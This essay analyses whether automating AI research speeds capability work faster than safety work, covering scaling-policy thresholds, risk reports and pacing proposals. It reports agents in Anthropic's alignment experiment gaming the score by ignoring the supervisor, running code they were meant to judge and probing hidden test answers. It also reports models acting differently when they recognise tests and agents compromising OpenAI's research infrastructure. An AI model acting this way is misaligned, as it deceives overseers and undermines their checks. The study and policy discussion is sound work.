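The paper's deadline makes the two years look alarming. It recommends that, by the time agents "automate most internal research and engineering", developers understand every safety-critical detail of how they build and test their systems and have tools to detect agents misusing compute. A company reaches this threshold when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If agents multiply everyone's labour by u, the company would have u/2 after the layoffs and 1 without agents, so it reaches the threshold once u exceeds 2.

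Estimates based on Anthropic's code in spring 2026 ranged from 1.2 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the company had reached the threshold by then. Cotra's later estimate of about 10 would put it far past the threshold. That was about eighteen months after the paper appeared, so a company that immediately started on the paper's two-year schedule would still have been late, although two years is a rough judgement and some measures surely take less time.

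### Why AI may help capability research more

Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to score. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can give the model a set of problems, count the correct answers, change something and try again. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026.

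Alignment researchers want models to be honest, to accept correction and not to seek power. They have few good ways to measure these properties and still disagree about how to define some of them. For example, they disagree about what a model should do in an emergency if two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. An AI agent can't optimise a model's behaviour in such cases until somebody has decided what good behaviour would be.

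Even a plausible score can mislead, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time unless it recognises a test, in which case it always behaves well. If it recognises 29% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.1%. An agent trying to halve that number could make the model behave better, or it could leave the 10% rate unchanged and raise the share of tests the model recognises to about 65%. Both changes produce the same score, and the agent may not detect which one it has made.

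Lermen says models can't fake high performance on capability tests in this way. This is mostly true of the model being tested, which can't solve a hard problem by pretending. But the agents running the research can still inflate a score, as Epoch AI's agents did with repeated training runs. Capability research also includes work without a clear score, such as deciding which small experiments are informative about large models.

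Pachocki, who works at a leading AI company, writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. This gives some support to Lermen's argument about what research agents achieve. Pachocki is describing what models learn, but clear feedback helps in both cases.

### How much slower can safety research be?

Safety research doesn't have to speed up as much as capability research to keep pace with capability progress, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs.

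Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that agents make execution ten times faster and that execution is 90% of capability research. This multiplies effective research labour by 5.3. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, methods improve 2.3 times as fast. If better methods supplied half of all progress before automation, models improve about 1.65 times as fast overall, and safety research only has to speed up by that much to keep pace.

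The table applies the same formulas to safety research, with different assumptions about how much of it agents can make ten times faster:

| Share of safety research that agents speed up | Labour uplift | Speed of safety research | Safety research per step, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.82 |
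| 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

On these assumptions, safety research falls behind only if agents can speed up less than about 70% of it. Lermen's argument makes it plausible that agents can speed up only a small share of the work on what alignment means. They could plausibly speed up much more of the work that involves running known tests on new models or fixing measured faults, which agents already did in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Lermen gives reasons to expect an imbalance but doesn't measure it, so he hasn't shown whether the share for safety research as a whole is below 70%.

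Safety research that needs few chips would benefit more from extra labour than research that needs many. If labour were the only input, speeding up half of the work would raise safety research per step by 10% instead of lowering it by 18%. Companies can also move researchers, agents and chips from capabilities to safety. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritises automated AI research and alignment, so companies have some choice about what they speed up. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending, which would let outsiders see those choices.

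The table covers only research. A safety method that agents discover in a week still has to be assessed by outsiders and put into use, and both steps take calendar time.

### Anthropic's automated alignment experiment

The most informative test of these claims is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%.

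Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open-weight models. The weak one labelled examples of which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and the strong one had to learn from those labels. The score was

performance gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the best possible result were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap between them would mean 64.6% accuracy, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

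The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code. The agents cost about $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had an advantage in this comparison. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in about 112 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' 800. The people were also adjusting known methods, while the agents started with those adjusted versions and could invent new methods. But a company can start another 800 agent-hours of work immediately, much faster than it could hire another dozen alignment researchers.

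The agents made much more progress when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each example had in training. Without these hints, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. A detailed workflow made them worse because it stopped them from running small tests of an idea before committing to it.

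Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat replies, also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Another of their top methods recovered 75% on mathematics but made results on programming worse.

When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their fuller account as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The method that recovered 97% may therefore not have been tested in production. The researchers suspect their way of getting Sonnet 4 to express its preferences was too simple. One failed trial is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at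 scale, but a company can't count a safety method as finished until it works on the models people use.

The agents cheated in several ways. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified them, but when they fixed the environment, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could submit results stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

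Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. The agents still saved them a lot of work overall, because understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

The experiment supports both Lermen's premise and the case against him. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective score, and says that most alignment problems are less neat and that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. The result shows that agents can greatly speed up the part of safety research that can be scored. But if that part is only half the work, raising its speed-up from 10 to 100 increases the labour uplift only from 1.8 to 2.0. The share of the work that can be scored matters much more, and this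 experiment couldn't measure it.

Anthropic hopes that the same line of research could produce agents that automate more of alignment research. If weak supervisors could reliably train stronger models across many subjects, researchers could use the method to train agents to judge work that has no simple score, such as the design of a research project. This hope depends on methods transferring to problems and models unlike those on which the agents developed them, so the failed production test matters most here.

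### Stronger models as a help to safety

Faster progress could also give safety researchers better tools. Pachocki argues that advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress in AI. Training on human feedback made early assistants possible, and researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only after developers built models that reasoned in writing. He also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

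If he is right, slowing capability research would slow some safety research too, and the ratio between them might not improve. His argument is a good reason to want more capable models, but a weaker reason to build the next one quickly, because researchers can get twice as much safety work from a useful model if they have eight months with it instead of four. The argument therefore fits a plan of advancing until models can do good alignment research and then slowing down, which works only if people can trust that research.

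Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. He expects some future agents to pursue their own aims and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Capable, aligned models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. A company that slowed down alone could leave defenders with weaker tools while attackers' models kept improving.

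If closed models are five and a half months ahead of open-weight models, the middle of AISI's range, and their developers halve their pace while open-weight developers keep theirs, the lead disappears in roughly eleven months.

Open-weight developers learn from the leading companies. Lermen cites a study in which researchers trained open models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers about chemistry, and the open models gained dangerous chemistry capabilities. Faster progress at the leading companies can therefore strengthen attackers as well as defenders. Kahn notes that GPT-6 Astra, though better aligned, is the first model OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

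### Are Pachocki's two positions consistent?

In the same essay, Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Kahn finds this somewhat contradictory and calls the defensive argument circular, because the proposed defense against the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI.

A company can have a good reason to build a defence when the danger comes from somebody else's models, because it doesn't control them. The argument becomes circular when every leading company makes it, because each then treats the others' progress as a reason to hurry.

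Pachocki's two positions are compatible in principle. Defenders need good models before attackers have equally good ones, which depends on developers' relative speed, while the amount of safety work that can be done at each step of model development depends on their absolute speed. If all the leading developers slowed down together, and less careful developers didn't overtake them, defenders could keep their lead and safety researchers would have more time. This explains why Pachocki wants international coordination as well as voluntary slowdowns.

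They are harder to reconcile for a company acting alone. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. OpenAI is thus helping to set a pace that its chief scientist doesn't endorse for the field. He says the company will hold back further scaling when necessary, but the essay doesn't define "maximum speed" or "much longer", so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has acted on his warning.

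rahulxyz thinks people should ignore such warnings from AI companies, because the companies kept releasing models that beat their previous scores after calling for a slower pace. Those releases show that the companies didn't stop. They don't show whether the companies moved more slowly than they could have, which would require knowing what they held back.

The need for alignment also limits how much speed the defensive argument can justify. Pachocki wants defenders to have "powerful, aligned AI". A system that protects a power grid needs extensive access to it, so a misaligned one would be a threat with better access than an outside attacker. If a company trains such a model before it can check the model's alignment, defenders can't yet use it safely.

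## Rules that treat speed as a warning sign, and attempts to set a pace

If faster development means less safety work for each step of progress, a company could treat its own speed as a warning sign. Leading AI companies already publish policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Most of the thresholds in these policies describe what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some companies have added thresholds for automated research that are based on how fast their models improve.

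### Ability and speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had one threshold based on automation and another based on speed. A model would reach level 4 in AI research and development if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Level 5 was defined by a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It counted an acceleration as dramatic if two years of growth at that rate, roughly 1,000-fold, happened in one year.

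Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no entry-level test. The company now considers its threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automated research.

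Anthropic considers progress to have accelerated dramatically if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. It compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

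Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress.

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed a threshold for software progress, excluding growth in training compute. He considers AI dangerous if it could make a company's software improve three times as fast as in 2020–23, and treats twice as fast as the warning sign. For example, a company that used to halve the compute it needed for training every 12 months would reach the dangerous level if it now did so every four months, which would cut the compute needed to one eighth in a year.

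OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher bar. One sign that AI has reached its "critical" level for self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and gives twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

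The equal-weights formulas from earlier put these thresholds on one scale:

| Threshold | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up overall | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's warning sign | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Davidson's dangerous level | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Anthropic's 2026 test and Google DeepMind's example | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| OpenAI's 2025 test | 9 | 5 | 81 |

The comparison is rough because each threshold has a different baseline period. Still, Anthropic's threshold is at about the speed Davidson considers dangerous in itself, and OpenAI's models could improve four times as fast as in 2024 without meeting OpenAI's speed threshold.

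### Why Anthropic's test changed

Tests of what models can do were running out. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic's admission that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models have crossed various thresholds for AI research. Once a model passes all of a company's tests of junior research, the company no longer knows how close the model is to replacing a junior researcher.

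Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in so small a group.

METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Its reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's own tests of the model reassured them, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

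METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Amdahl's law shows how large it could be. If execution is 90% of research and agents make it 100 times faster, the labour uplift is 9.2. Under the equal-weights assumptions, that is just enough to double the pace of progress, even though people still set all the direction and no model could replace any of them. A company that asked only whether AI could do a researcher's whole job would miss this doubling.

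The speed test in the July policy covers this case. But the ability test is now much harder to meet, because it requires AI to replace the entire research staff instead of one junior researcher. A model that did all of the junior research and none of the senior research would have reached the old level 4. Under the new policy, it would qualify only if progress also doubled. One defense of this change is that replacing junior researchers is dangerous mainly because it speeds up progress, which Anthropic now measures directly. However, the company has given up a warning that might have come earlier.

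In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worries that companies revise their thresholds once they have crossed them. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But four months after setting the new threshold, Anthropic warned investors that it might be about to meet it, which suggests the company did not choose a threshold it could easily stay below.

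### What crossing the threshold requires

The bigger change is in what Anthropic promises. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, began separating the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

When Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In the July version, these include:

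- keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and unusual training data;
- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including examination of the model's internal workings;
- risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

Anthropic calls the targets in its roadmap public goals, not "hard commitments". Meeting them would increase oversight capacity, but none is a commitment to slow down.

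The company's recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around its controls. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

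Davidson proposes that companies pause at the warning sign unless they already have strong protections. He lists security that can withstand a well-resourced state, safeguards good enough to guarantee that misaligned AI isn't corrupting the development of later models, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. He also suggests a speed limit, where a company works out how fast it can safely advance with its current procedures and commits not to go faster.

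His proposal is a rough research note, and he says the protections need much more work, but it connects the measurement to a decision. If a company crosses a speed threshold and keeps going at the same speed with better logs, people may see more of what the agents do, but they have no more time to act on it.

### The threshold in use

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had mastered its best tests. Since those tests were no longer informative, much depended on whether the company's actual speed-up was above or below 2. The company privately estimated it at just below 2.

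In its November verdict on that report, METR said that the risk was low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

Anthropic changed its own position in the same week, stating in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who quotes the filing, argues that the company has already met it.

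The condition about causes is easy to satisfy, since automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and METR thinks AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The doubling is harder to establish. METR's main estimate is 1.9, just short of 2, but nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The choice of baseline could matter more. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires comparing it with the fastest pace the company had sustained. If Anthropic's best three generations of models had improved 20% faster than the average, a 1.9-fold acceleration would fall to 1.6-fold.

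Cotra still has the better argument, because the policy also applies when Anthropic merely expects a doubling. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently meet the threshold, which is close to saying that it expects to.

Davidson's warning sign would probably have appeared earlier. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. With equal weights, an overall speed-up of 1.5 corresponds to a doubling in software progress, the point at which Davidson would have a company pause or show that its protections are in place.

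Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report anyway during its work at the company, but the redactions prevent anyone else from repeating the judgement.

### Speed becomes visible too late

A company can measure its pace only after the progress has happened. Suppose that progress doubles in speed overnight and the company tracks its average pace over the past 12 months:

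| Time since the change | Measured speed-up | Progress since the change, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 6 months' worth |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1 year's worth |
| 12 months | 2 | 2 years' worth |

By the time the measurement reaches 2, the company has taken three steps of the size that used to take eight months each.

The delay is worse if progress keeps accelerating. If the pace doubles every year, then by the time the 12-month average reaches twice the old pace, the current pace is already about 2.8 times the old one.

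Measuring over shorter periods would reveal a change sooner but cause more false alarms, because a company releases few models in a few months and one of them may be unusually good. Davidson therefore suggests waiting for three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less, measured every two months. If AI is very likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth in six months.

He adds a test of ability in case the acceleration is sudden. A company might give each new model ten research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them unaided won't speed up research much. The test only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up itself. If a model passed and the company still doubted that it was dangerous, a few employees could use it in a controlled trial while development paused. If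 the company then decided to continue, it would review that decision every month for half a year.

This was a good plan in March 2025, when models still failed such tests. It is less useful now that Anthropic's models have mastered the company's best ones, because a test that every new model passes gives no warning about any particular model. Harder tests could help, but they take time to build. Anthropic's solution is to count expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. That could remove the delay, but it makes the threshold depend on a forecast by the company that would have to act on it.

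### Measuring what comes before speed

Companies could also track the changes inside their research that come before faster progress. The GovAI researchers and their co-author who wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation* propose a set of metrics for this purpose. The main ones are:

| Metric | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Tests and controlled trials on research tasks | Whether AI helps capability research more than safety research |
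| Staff surveys | How much more productive people in different teams think AI makes them |
| How researchers spend their time | How much work people still do, and how much of it is checking |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents have begun to set direction |
| Retrospective studies of oversight | How many errors got past review |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine the people or controls supervising them |
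| Lists of AI permissions | What agents can do without asking anyone |
| Researcher headcount | Whether the company is replacing people |
| Distribution of compute | How many chips go to experiments, training and running agents |
| Capital's share of research spending | How far spending has moved from people to machines |

Several of these would supply numbers that researchers now have to guess, such as the share of work that is execution and the share of chips used for experiments.

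No single metric is reliable. Capital's share of spending rises when agents replace people, but also when chips become more expensive. If researchers spend less time on review, they may have better tools or they may have stopped reading the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend interpreting the metrics together. They would be worried, for example, if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

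The paper's central quantity is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The capacity to check work does not close the gap if a company decides that using it is not worthwhile. Automation can narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. But faster progress raises the need for oversight even if the number of decisions stays the same, because each decision to train another model may lead to a larger jump in capability.

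Some of the metrics would be easy to collect, because companies already know their headcount and how they divide their chips. Studying which errors escaped review would take much more work. Because companies may regard the figures as commercial secrets, the paper suggests that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would not show how far Anthropic differs from Google DeepMind, which is what outsiders most want to know at present.

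### What happened when OpenAI restricted training

OpenAI has published the best evidence of what happens when a company limits its own research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs its isolated training environments, later restoring it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing power OpenAI used for experiments on Astra, its newest class of models, went to testing the new protections.

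On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a narrower limit, allowing researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for Astra fell by another 59.2%. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI.

Those three figures imply that Astra's share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while total chip use fell by only about 2%. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, 2% less compute makes methods improve about 1% more slowly.

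The effect on progress was probably larger. Researchers had presumably been using those chips on Astra because they expected to learn the most from it, so moving the chips to other models meant a loss that the number of chips doesn't measure. OpenAI also describes only one week and only reinforcement learning.

The August limit was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, not to slow research, so it makes no difference what the other chips are used for. Substitution is a problem when a limit is supposed to delay progress. A training method that researchers develop on a smaller model in August may work on Astra in September, and progress then catches up as soon as the restriction ends.

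A limit on all experiments would have more effect, but it would have to be severe to undo the speed-up from AI. Suppose a ninefold labour uplift makes a company's models improve twice as fast as before. If labour and compute are weighted equally, the company would have to cut its experimental compute to 44% of the old trend to reduce the acceleration from 2 to 1.5, and to a ninth of that trend to return to the old pace. It could instead use fewer agents, or spend some of its chips on something other than making models more capable.

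OpenAI similarly expects compute to move to other uses whenever new controls appear, and argues that any discussion of pace should cover where the restricted compute goes.

### Pacing as a change of use

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. The letter calls for the ability to slow down later, so people can support it without agreeing that anyone should slow down now.

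In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They found some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. They were less sure how much this would speed up progress, because Anthropic's measurements showed a faster trend after its Mythos models while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent change. METR's report, published three months later, strengthens the case for an acceleration at Anthropic.

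Fist and colleagues argue that "pacing" is too vague to be a policy. They propose a conditional version, in which a government would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

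In principle, IFP's plan addresses the problem shown in OpenAI's figures, because it specifies where the chips should go. When OpenAI restricted Astra, researchers moved the chips to training and experiments on other models. Under the plan, more chips would go to serving customers or to safety research. This depends on being able to tell safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

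Most of the report's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, and joint guidelines with China on managing rapid growth in capabilities. Fist and colleagues also want tighter controls on chip exports. A larger American lead would let American companies slow down for longer without losing it, but China might then suspect that a joint slowdown was meant to keep it behind.

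### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to *When AI builds itself*, several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

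Arms control treaties have solved problems like this, but the inspection methods and trust they relied on took decades to build. AI is also easier to hide, because a training run takes place inside an ordinary-looking data centre, on chips with many legitimate uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead.

Automated research makes the problem harder. Davidson notes that companies can now largely rule out a sudden leap by a rival because they know roughly how many chips it has. If software alone can improve quickly, a rival could leap ahead with the chips it already owns.

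What inspectors need to see also depends on the kind of limit. They might be able to confirm that a data centre has shut down just by measuring its power use, but to confirm that it has stopped one kind of research, they have to know what its chips are computing. Someone counting busy chips at OpenAI in August would have seen a fall of about 2% in the workloads the company analysed, and could not have known that its most advanced model had lost more than half of its share. The narrow limits that burden companies least are therefore the hardest to verify. IFP proposes prize competitions, hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre to help make such checks possible.

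### Slowing down alone

A company can already slow down on its own, without any of these mechanisms. Anthropic argues that this would accomplish much less because it would only change which company leads. In its scaling policy, it also warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

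This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, especially if its rivals are close behind and less careful, but a weak objection to a short pause. If a company pauses for two weeks, as OpenAI did with part of its research, a rival that continues at its usual speed gains at most two weeks. A company with a lead of several months can wait for a safeguard that will be a month late and still be ahead.

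Any company that believes its rivals are less careful can also use this argument as an excuse, and most companies probably do believe that. Davidson includes an exception to his speed limit for the same reason, but only where the company would fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", so a company that wants to go faster would have to prove that its rival is less cautious. Anthropic reverses this burden of proof by promising to follow its recommendations for the industry only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

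### Limits in law

A law could bind all the companies in one country at once, which would remove part of this problem. As of 4 December 2026, none of the proposals in the US Congress had become law.

The proposal that deals most directly with speed is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see new models before the public does, which would shorten the delay in measuring speed. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is a little over two steps at the old pace of eight months per step, or four and a half at double that pace.

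Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval could give testers more time, but a rule that applies only to releases wouldn't stop a company from using the model for its own research, which is where the speed-up comes from.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

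The narrower ban would have to define how much of the work AI must do before the law applies. If it covered only systems that develop their successors without people, OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it didn't apply to them because their staff still choose the goals, and progress could double in speed without anyone breaking the law. If it covered any AI that helps to build better AI, it would prohibit most of the research these companies now do. A limit on the measured pace of progress would avoid this problem, but regulators would need a better measure than one that can put the same company's acceleration at either 1.1 or 2.9.
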